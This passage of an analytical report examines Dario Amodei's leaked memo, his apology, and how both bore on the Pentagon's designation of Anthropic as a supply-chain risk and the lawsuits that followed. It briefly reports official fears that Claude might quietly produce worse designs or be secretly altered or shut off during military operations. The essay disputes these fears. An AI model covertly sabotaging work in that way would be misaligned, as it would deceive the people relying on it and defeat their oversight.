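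The officials had a better claim to an apology than the president did. Amodei was still negotiating with them when he told more than 2,000 people that they were acting in bad faith. The charge that Trump favours people who flatter him and give him money is ordinary political criticism, which needs no apology, though the word "dictator" made it ruder. But Trump had called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs" that same afternoon, and Michael had called Amodei a liar with a "God complex" the night before, both in public. Neither man seems to have apologised. Their insults make it hard to see the government as the injured party, though they don't excuse Amodei from any apology he owed.

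Trump does not seem to have answered the apology publicly. In the Politico interview published the same day, he said that Anthropic was "in trouble" and went straight on to praise Hegseth's work at the Pentagon, according to Mediaite's *Trump Rages at AI Giant He Fired ‘Like Dogs’*. Mediaite links his anger to the company's refusal to give the military full access to its technology, and nothing in the quotation refers to the memo. But one administration official told Axios that the memo could wreck the chances of a settlement, and people familiar with the matter told Albergotti that the administration was furious about it.

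Michael gave the Pentagon's fullest response. After posting that no negotiations with Anthropic were active, he explained on the All-In podcast, hosted by technology investors, why he did not want defence contractors to use Claude. Albergotti quotes his remarks, which came out on Friday 6 March. Anthropic trains Claude using a "constitution", a document about how the model should behave. Michael thought this document, along with the company's culture and people, might give Claude a "policy bias" that could affect anything an engineer designed with it. He was happy for Boeing to use Claude to build commercial jets ("have at it") but not fighter jets, "because I don't trust what the outputs may be".

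An apology could not have answered this objection, which was about the product rather than anything Amodei had said. The argument is also weak as it stands. Claude's training might lead it to refuse a request, but the engineer would notice. For Michael's worry to be justified, Claude would have to quietly design a worse aircraft, and he offered no example of it doing anything like that. Every large AI company trains its models to follow some set of values, so he would also have to show that Anthropic's were more dangerous than OpenAI's. The Pentagon itself was using Claude to support operations in Iran that week.

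Michael did concede an exception for civilian work in his Boeing example. Hegseth's post of 27 February had made none, though Amodei had told customers that the law required roughly such an exception.

### OpenAI's leaders and staff

Amodei owed Altman a retraction if the accusation of lying was false, and very little if it was true. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had less to complain about. His donation is a matter of record, so he could object only to the inference that it had bought OpenAI favour.

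Altman replied indirectly on the day of the apology, saying it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. He was implying that Amodei would not work with an elected government because he disliked its leader. Nolan took this as a veiled answer to Amodei's line about "dictator-style praise", which had implied that Altman flattered the president.

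The principle is reasonable, but it fits Anthropic poorly. The company had worked for this administration since 2025 and had refused only two uses of its model. Declining a contract term and going to court are normal in a democracy. Someone who shares Michael's view that Anthropic wanted a veto over the military would find Altman's remark fairer. Altman was responding to the charge of flattery and did not address the charge of lying.

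OpenAI's employees had the strongest claim to an apology. Amodei had told his own staff that these employees believed whatever Altman told them, but he had no good evidence that they were gullible, and many had taken his side. Most of them are also not public figures. Researchers at two AI companies had signed an open letter that week, quoted by Fortune (2026), warning that the Pentagon was "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in". The signatories thought this would work only if each company's staff didn't know where the others stood, and Amodei's claim about OpenAI's employees made that problem worse.

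OpenAI was also lobbying against the designation. On the day the memo leaked, its policy lead Connie LaRossa told a conference that "our red lines were the same as Anthropic's", according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026). OpenAI also belongs to the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group that wrote to the department that day expressing concern about the threatened designation. This support doesn't show that Altman had told the truth the previous week, because OpenAI had its own reasons to oppose the designation. The government could use the same power against any supplier, including OpenAI.

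In his written statement, Amodei did not apologize specifically to OpenAI's employees, and in the interview he spoke more kindly of their company's contract than of them. They do not seem to have responded as a group. Nolan reported that people who had been broadly sympathetic to Anthropic complained on their behalf.

### Anthropic's own employees

Amodei had not insulted his own staff, but he had given them arguments that he then publicly disowned. An employee who had spent the week telling friends at OpenAI that Altman was spinning them, as Amodei had more or less asked, would have learned from the company website on Thursday that the memo did not reflect Amodei's considered views. Amodei did not specify in the statement which parts of the memo he still stood by.

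The employees also had money at stake. Reuters reported that Anthropic was letting them sell shares to investors, so a worsening dispute might have lowered the price they got. The denial that Anthropic had leaked the memo also made them the obvious suspects, since hardly anyone else had been able to read it.

Amodei came closest to addressing Anthropic's staff when he called 27 February "a difficult day for the company", though he may have said more internally. Staff don't seem to have protested publicly over the memo or the apology, but that doesn't mean they were content, because they could object on Slack. According to an opinion piece in The Washington Times (2026), Business Insider reported that "people just argue with Dario" there.

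### The investors' bind

Anthropic's investors were already unhappy before the memo came out. Some told Reuters they were frustrated that Amodei had antagonised Pentagon officials instead of cultivating them, and the complaint about "an ego and diplomacy problem" referred to this, not to the memo. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* that the company's best-known backers had stayed silent in public. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, declined to take Anthropic's side when the subject came up in a meeting with Hegseth, according to a Semafor report cited by Fortune (2026). Amazon belongs to the trade group that wrote to the department, so it was willing to object alongside other companies but not by itself.

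The investors worried more about losing business customers than about losing the Pentagon. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $19 billion a year, according to Reuters, up from $14 billion a few weeks earlier. Business customers provided about 80% of revenue, or roughly $15 billion a year. If customers accounting for a tenth of that $15 billion had left to avoid the administration's attention, Anthropic would have lost about $1.5 billion a year, 15 times the maximum from the Pentagon.

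Continued defiance might frighten off the businesses that provided most of Anthropic's revenue, which was a reason to make peace. But defiance had also helped the company. Claude had reached the top of Apple's app chart, and admirers were chalking messages of encouragement on the pavement outside Anthropic's headquarters. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that Amodei's stand could help recruit idealistic engineers. Some investors told Reuters that if Amodei appeared to capitulate, he would alienate employees and consumers who had come to Anthropic because of that stand.

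An apology for tone was a sensible response to this problem, because Amodei could be more polite to the government without giving up either of the two exceptions. But his new supporters, most of whom had not read the contract language, could easily mistake it for a surrender.

At least one writer reacted much as the investors had feared. In *Dario Amodei Issues Groveling Apology for Daring to Criticize Trump*, Tangermann wrote that Amodei had seemed to be "sticking to his guns" over surveillance and killer drones but was now "desperate to kiss the ring". Amodei had kept his position on both surveillance and weapons, so Tangermann was reacting to whom he apologised to. But people who admired Amodei for standing up to Trump, and not for the details of a procurement contract, had some reason to feel let down.

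In April, an anonymous Anthropic shareholder complained about the memo to the New York Post, saying "any normal CEO" would know he was "risking a lot by saying this all in writing", according to The Washington Times. The shareholder objected to Amodei putting his opinions in writing rather than to the opinions themselves, so a promise to be more careful on Slack would have answered this complaint better than an apology to the government did. The complaint is weak evidence of what investors in general thought, because Anthropic had more than 270 of them and this one was quoted in a tabloid and then in an opinion piece hostile to Amodei.

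### Whether he should have written it, and whether he should have apologised

Few commentators defended Amodei's decision to write the memo. Albergotti objected that the staff already knew where Amodei stood. That is true of the red lines, which Amodei had explained publicly on Thursday, but it is less fair to the rest of the memo. OpenAI had announced its deal that night, and employees who wondered why Anthropic had turned down something similar could not have found the answer in Thursday's statement. Amodei could have explained the reason to them without mentioning dictators.

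Once the memo was out, the practical case for apologising was strong. Martin Peers of The Information called for a "full-throated apology", arguing that Amodei had been working towards a compromise with the Pentagon and that his candour had now endangered it. Peers did not argue that the memo was false, and described it as "the unvarnished truth" in Amodei's view. He would presumably have found the written apology too weak, since it left out the line about praise.

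The harshest reactions were about how the apology looked. Siegler, in *When Knees Buckle, then Bend, then Break*, found the Economist clip painful to watch and compared Amodei to Theon Greyjoy, a swaggering nobleman in *Game of Thrones* whose captor tortures him until he becomes a cringing servant. He conceded that this was harsh. He also thought Amodei "had no choice", and that "his mistake was in thinking that he did".

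Amodei had choices, though Siegler suggests otherwise. A week earlier he had refused the department's ultimatum, knowing that the consequences might be far worse than an awkward interview. He could have said nothing about the memo, or apologised only to OpenAI's staff. Siegler's argument that he had no alternative therefore doesn't show that Tangermann was unfair to mock him for grovelling. The comparison with Reek is also inaccurate, because Reek obeys his captor and Amodei was about to sue the department. Siegler does describe well how the clip felt to someone who had enjoyed Amodei's earlier defiance.

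Albergotti was kinder about Amodei himself. He called Amodei "a fast learner" who was adapting to no longer running a research group, and thought it would be short-sighted of the board to replace him with a professional manager. The board kept him, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still named him as chief executive in October. Albergotti was writing a day after the apology, when there was little evidence that Amodei had learned anything. One of Amodei's Slack messages had already leaked and embarrassed him in 2025, but he had kept writing them and had not promised to stop. His remarks in June about dishonesty at OpenAI suggest that he had not become much more diplomatic about Altman, though he made them in an interview, not in a message that leaked. Albergotti also wondered whether Anthropic could "hold onto its soul" if Amodei became a more calculating leader.

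Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon official now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, argued that the government should tolerate the friction. He warned that punishing Amodei for the leak would make technology companies warier of defence work, according to TBPN Digest (2026). Many of their leaders and engineers already have doubts about the military or the president, and presumably they would hesitate to work with the Pentagon if a rude private message could lose them its business. Amodei's critics could reply that a chief executive damages a working relationship when he tells his staff that a customer is acting in bad faith, whoever leaks the message. That might be a good reason to buy from another supplier, but not to call the company a security risk.

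Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had made a similar point before the memo leaked. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the solution was to cancel the contract and that "going on a jihad against Anthropic" was a much greater escalation.

The law professor Kimberly Wehle was among the writers who defended some of the memo's claims. According to Albergotti, she argued in The Hill that AI "is not democratically elected" and that the Constitution would cease to govern if AI took over the decisions of Congress, the president or the courts. Her argument supports limits on government use of AI, a position Amodei had never taken back, but it does not support his accusations against Altman or his remark about Trump.

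Robo Rhythms went further and called the apology itself the mistake, arguing that later events had proved the memo right. But Amodei apologised for his tone and withdrew none of his claims, so he could have been right about OpenAI's safeguards and still have had something to apologise for. The better argument against the apology is that Amodei said the memo did not reflect his considered views, which gave everyone who disliked its claims an easy reason to ignore them, including the ones he still believed.

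### The October securities filing

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published the prospectus for its planned stock market flotation. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages describe risks to the business, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Nolan's headline includes Amodei's reputation among those risks, along with the feud with the Pentagon and human extinction.

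A company has good reason to list every risk it can think of, because shareholders may sue over one it left out. Listing Amodei's reputation as a risk therefore doesn't show that Anthropic expected his reputation to hurt the company. The memo also wouldn't be the only reason to list it. Amodei is the public face of the company and has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, a danger few chief executives attribute to their own industry.

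The warnings about the government are closer to the memo's subject. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its position on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". In February, Amodei had told his staff that the administration disliked Anthropic partly because it supported AI regulation and was frank about the technology's effects. The prospectus presents much the same idea as a risk to shareholders, in more neutral language.

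The investors' worry from March also appears in the prospectus. According to Nolan, it warns that the Pentagon dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the court cases end, and that customers might delay buying from Anthropic, decide not to buy, or ask for extra contract protections.

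## Whether the memo or the apology changed the outcome

Two days after the leak, Albergotti wrote that the memo had done Anthropic great damage. People involved in the discussions told him that the White House had been looking for a way to calm the dispute so that the military could keep using Claude. When The Information published the memo, he wrote, the administration was furious, and the memo "egged them on" to carry out the threat to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk.

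According to that account, the leak caused the designation and ended a promising negotiation. Amodei's April meeting with White House officials suggests a third claim, that his apology repaired relations with the government. Albergotti had to rely on his sources, but many of the department's own papers have since come out in the lawsuits, and their dates help to test all three claims.

### The papers of 2 to 5 March

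Most of these dates come from the August ruling by Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Monday 2 March | Emil Michael finishes a four-page memorandum that calls Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat" |
| Tuesday 3 March | Two senior officials recommend a designation, and Hegseth signs it |
| Wednesday 4 March, morning | Michael emails Amodei: "I think we are very close here" |
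| Wednesday 4 March | The Information publishes Amodei's memo, reportedly 17 minutes after Michael's email |
| Wednesday 4 March, 8:48 p.m. | Hegseth's letter reaches Anthropic |
| Thursday 5 March | The department's chief information officer orders Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Amodei apologises, after which Michael posts that no negotiation is active |

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later appeal ruling, dates the removal order to 6 March, but the difference in dates does not affect the analysis here.

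Michael's four-page risk assessment was the department's entire written case for the designation. The department's rules call for its under secretary for intelligence to write the assessment, but Michael, who is in charge of research and engineering, wrote it while he was negotiating with Amodei. He later told the court that a reorganisation had given his office the job. He called Anthropic a hostile company on Monday, then thanked Amodei on Wednesday for being quick with a draft contract.

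### Whether the leak caused the designation

The leak can't have caused Hegseth's decision to designate Anthropic. He announced it on 27 February, adding "This decision is final", and Amodei wrote the memo partly in response. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, the day before The Information published the memo.

Lin reached the same conclusion about the formal determination. She noted that the papers Hegseth signed do not mention the memo, and that nothing in the record suggests the government or the public knew of it by the time he signed them.

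An official could still have seen the memo before The Information published it. More than 2,000 people had a copy, and The Information may have asked the government for comment. But the government later cited the memo in court, so it had a good reason to say whether Hegseth had read it before signing. It also had a reason to keep quiet, since punishing a company for a rude private message about the president would look like retaliation. Even if Hegseth did see the memo early, it could only have reinforced a decision he had announced four days before.

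In his memorandum, Michael complained that Anthropic had "opted to publicly spat" with the department and had behaved in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". He must have meant the company's public statements and the news coverage of the talks rather than the leak, because he wrote this on 2 March, when Amodei's memo was still private.

Lin thought those public statements had provoked the government. It acted on 27 February, the day after Amodei publicly refused its terms, and she found that it wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it. If she is right, the statement of 26 February, for which Amodei has never apologised, was the text that harmed Anthropic most.

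Much of the rest of the government had also followed Trump's order and dropped Claude before the leak. On 27 February the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI service, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on 3 March.

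A weaker version of Albergotti's account is still possible. Hegseth had signed the designation on Tuesday, but Anthropic received nothing until Wednesday evening, after the leak. The department might have been holding the letter back while Michael tried to close a deal, and then sent it in anger. Albergotti's sources described officials following through on a threat, which would fit, since a signed letter is still partly a threat until it is sent.

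The timing is consistent with the memo having changed the outcome, but there are reasons to doubt that it did. Michael told Amodei by email on Wednesday morning that he was "running out of time", which suggests that a deadline was already close before the memo came out. Hegseth also wrote to the congressional committees that must be notified of a designation at the same time as he made it. If he had been keeping the designation in reserve, he would probably have waited to tell them. A day's delay between signing a letter and sending it isn't unusual in an organisation as large as the Pentagon.

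Anger at the leak might instead have affected how firmly the department enforced the designation. The chief information officer's order came after the leak and covered all of the department's systems, while Hegseth's letter of 3 March covered only national security systems. But the order was in line with earlier instructions. Trump had already told every agency to stop using Claude altogether, and the order gave staff 180 days, about the same as the six months that he and Hegseth had allowed on 27 February.

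The leak might have brought the letter forward by hours or days. The larger question is whether Michael and Amodei would have reached a deal without the leak, making the letter unnecessary.

### Whether the leak ended the talks

Michael wrote on the morning of 4 March that he had reviewed Amodei's latest draft with the department's lawyers. He appears to have attached revised contract language, and he wrote that he hoped it would work. The memo came out after that, and on 5 March Michael announced that there was no active negotiation.

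The timing is unlikely to be a coincidence. The two men's emails in the court record span 90 days, from 4 December to 4 March. If the talks had been equally likely to collapse on any of those days, the chance that they would do so on the day of the leak or the day after would have been about 1 in 45. But in those same two days, Hegseth's letter also arrived, Politico published Trump's remark about firing Anthropic "like dogs", and Amodei announced that he would go to court.

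The letter is the least convincing of these alternatives. Michael had written the risk assessment behind the designation, so he very probably knew on Wednesday morning that Hegseth had signed it, yet he was still negotiating. Amodei still sounded willing to talk on Thursday, after the letter had arrived. Both men seem to have thought, at least for a while, that they could reach a deal even after the designation was signed.

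Amodei's promise to sue is harder to rule out as a cause, because Michael posted his denial after reading or hearing about the statement that included the promise. Trump's interview could also have been enough, since an under secretary could hardly sign a contract with a company that the president was boasting of having fired.

There is also some evidence that the talks continued after the leak. Anthropic said they were still going when the letter arrived that evening, hours after publication if the reported gap of 17 minutes is right. Anthropic had an interest in saying so, since it made the designation look more arbitrary and the memo less important. But Michael's email supports the main point, that serious talks were under way that day.

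The talks had already continued after a refused ultimatum and public insults from Michael and Trump. The government argued in court that if it had been punishing speech, it would not have kept negotiating after Anthropic's public statements. This could suggest that officials would not have walked out over a leaked Slack post either.

Unlike in those polite public statements, Amodei accused the department of bad faith in the memo and mocked the flattery of the president. Michael could have ignored an insult to himself, but he would have found it much harder to take Hegseth or Trump a contract with the man who had written that. Together with what Albergotti's sources and the official who spoke to Axios said at the time, this makes it more likely than not that the leak helped end the talks.

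Lin wrote in her ruling that the record "plausibly supports" the idea that the government would have "quietly made a deal" after punishing Anthropic in public. This supports the view that a deal was within reach on 4 March and that Michael wasn't negotiating for show, though it is easy to read too much into her words.

This evidence doesn't prove that the leak destroyed the deal. Lin was answering the government's argument about its motives, and she did not consider why the talks stopped. The word "plausibly" is also cautious. Negotiators often write "very close" when they want the other side to sign, and Anthropic and the department had apparently also been close on 27 February, when the talks broke down over bulk data.

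A deal would not necessarily have undone the designation. Lin thought the government might have made a deal after punishing Anthropic, rather than instead of punishing it. Government lawyers later said the department feared Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have escaped the measures on 27 February simply by accepting the department's terms. A new contract for Claude would have been hard to combine with an order to remove it, so a deal would probably have led the government to ease the measures somewhat. Still, the memo may have lost Anthropic a contract without changing whether it was designated.

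### How the government used the memo

The government used the memo after Anthropic sued. On 17 March, 12 days after the apology, Michael cited The Information's article in a sworn declaration to Lin's court, and the government added the article to the official record of its decision.

The memo was useful to the government, whose case came to depend on trust because it could not show that Anthropic had sabotaged anything or had the technical means to interfere with Claude once the Department of War (DoW) had installed it. Amodei had written that "a lot of OpenAI and DoW messaging" was "straight up lies", so the accusation that deeply offended OpenAI was also aimed at the department. Because it came from Anthropic's chief executive in a private message, it was good evidence that the company's relationship with the department was hostile.

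The government could not use an article from 4 March to justify a determination from 3 March, because a judge reviewing this kind of decision asks whether officials had good reasons when they made it. Lin described the memo in one paragraph, pointed out that it had come to light too late, and did not return to it in the remaining 40 pages. She did not mention the apology.

The declaration was weak in other ways. In it, Michael also claimed that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. He dropped that claim in his next declaration, a week later, and wrote only about the risk in future updates.

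Lin did not need the memo to rule for Anthropic either. It gave only Amodei's opinion of why the administration disliked him, and she had the words of Trump, Hegseth and Michael to work from. Her first ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* of 26 March, suspended the measures against Anthropic until she could decide the whole case. On 27 August she found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair chance to respond, and misused section 3252. The department could still buy its AI from another company.

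### The memo in the D.C. Circuit

The memo did more harm in Washington. Lawfare explained that Anthropic had filed two cases because the department had invoked two laws. The challenge to the section 4713 designation went directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic asked for a stay, which would have suspended that designation while the judges considered the case, but they refused on 8 April.

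Judges deciding on a stay normally ask how likely the challenger is to win, whether it will suffer harm that nobody can later put right, and what a stay would do to the other side and the public. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the three judges declined to predict who would win and decided the matter by weighing the harms. Amodei's own words went onto the government's side of the scale three times:

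- They quoted his boast in the memo that the public "see us as the heroes (we're #2 in the App store now!)" as a sign that Anthropic had profited from its refusal.
- They quoted his statement of 5 March, in which he told customers that the "vast majority" of them were unaffected, when discussing how unclear Anthropic's losses were.
- They quoted "just straight up lies" from the memo to show how far relations with the department had deteriorated.

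In the last of these, the judges wrongly wrote that Amodei had "publicly" described the department's statements in this way. He had written to his employees, and somebody leaked the memo. The judges also cited the 5 March statement without mentioning that he had apologised in it for the memo they were quoting.

Amodei apologised mainly for tone, which may have mattered here. If he had withdrawn the accusation against the department, Anthropic's lawyers could have replied that the quotation no longer represented his position. They could still point to his line about "careful or considered views", but that answer is vaguer, and the judges evidently gave it no weight.

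Even without the memo, the judges would probably have refused the stay. Their main reason was that a stay would force the military to keep dealing with an unwanted supplier of critical technology during a war. They also mentioned the uses that Anthropic had forbidden, the department's reliance on it for updates, and an earlier disagreement over military operations. Two lawsuits already showed that relations were bad. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some unrecoverable losses, despite the App Store. Still, the ruling is the clearest documented case of the memo counting against Anthropic in an official decision.

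The reassurance to customers in the apology may have hurt Anthropic more than the memo did. The judges concluded that the company faced only "a relatively contained risk of financial harm", while Anthropic was telling Lin that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Both could be true, because the designation at issue in Washington was much narrower than Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic. Amodei could hardly have reassured customers on 5 March without also giving the government a statement it could use.

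Lin had blocked one designation, and the other remained in force. This was confusing enough that *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog run mostly by law professors, reproduced the order while its author was still working out how it fitted with Lin's injunction.

At the hearing on 19 May, the judges focused more on the technology than on Amodei's conduct. Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson had joined the April order quoting the memo, but the memo had evidently not turned her against Anthropic. She called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government"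 and saw no evidence of malice by the company.

Katsas and Rao ruled for the government on 25 September, with Henderson dissenting. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk. Bot Mutiny reports that the department's reasons, as the court described them, came largely from a memorandum by an under secretary. This was almost certainly Michael's memorandum of 2 March, in which case the leak played no part in those reasons.

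### Where the appeals stand

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The request was still undecided on 20 November, according to Morse (2026) in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* Morse thought the full court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing would not guarantee a different result.

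The argument is now largely about what Congress meant, and neither Amodei's temper nor his apology has much bearing on that. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words describe different threats.

In the California case, the government appealed to the Ninth Circuit on 2 April against Lin's March injunction, but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled. Lin's final decision in August replaced the temporary injunction, so the government would have to get that decision overturned to restore the section 3252 designation.

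### Whether the apology repaired relations

Relations with the Pentagon did not noticeably improve after the apology. Michael denied that there were any active talks, then explained on a podcast why he didn't trust Claude to design weapons. Anthropic sued on 9 March, and eight days later Michael used the memo against the company. Amodei had probably already apologised to him by then, since Amodei said he had apologised to officials and Michael was his main contact at the department.

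The department had not softened its position by the summer. Anthropic had asked it to reconsider the designation, and the docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* shows that the company had an answer by 4 June. The department presumably refused, because Anthropic soon had a second petition before the court. The department kept fighting both cases and would not agree to an order even against Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity.

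Relations with the White House and other agencies did improve. On 17 April Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on Mythos, a new model that Anthropic had announced on 7 April for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's head of public sector work called the talks "productive and constructive" in a declaration to Lin's court. Lin cited news reports from about the same time that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. The National Security Agency is part of the Pentagon, which was then still defending its view that Anthropic was a danger to military systems.

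Lin treated all this as evidence that the government had never really feared sabotage. The same events also suggest that the apology did not repair relations, which improved first at the White House rather than at the Department of War. Amodei had apologised privately to people at the department, but had avoided saying whether he would apologise to Trump.

Mythos explains the pattern better. Officials wanted a model that could help protect government systems, and only Anthropic could supply Mythos. Anthropic had briefed several agencies before the public announcement and committed substantial resources to the work at no cost to its national security customers. There is little sign that the government warmed to Anthropic in the month between the apology and these briefings becoming public, but there are many signs that it did soon afterwards.

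The apology could still have helped. A White House official who wanted Mythos would have found it easier to invite Amodei after he had apologised for the line about "dictator-style praise" than if he were standing by it. An apology can also stop a quarrel from getting worse, and a court file wouldn't show that. But the documents show that the administration stayed angry in the lawsuit it was trying to win, while becoming friendly where it had something to gain. It might well have behaved the same way if Amodei had never apologised.

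The memo did not end all support for Anthropic at OpenAI either. On 13 March, nine days after reading that they were "sort of a gullible bunch", a group of OpenAI employees joined colleagues from Google in filing a brief in support of Anthropic at the D.C. Circuit, writing in their personal capacities. They did so again in April. Many people at OpenAI had backed Anthropic's red lines before the leak, so the apology can't explain much of their support.
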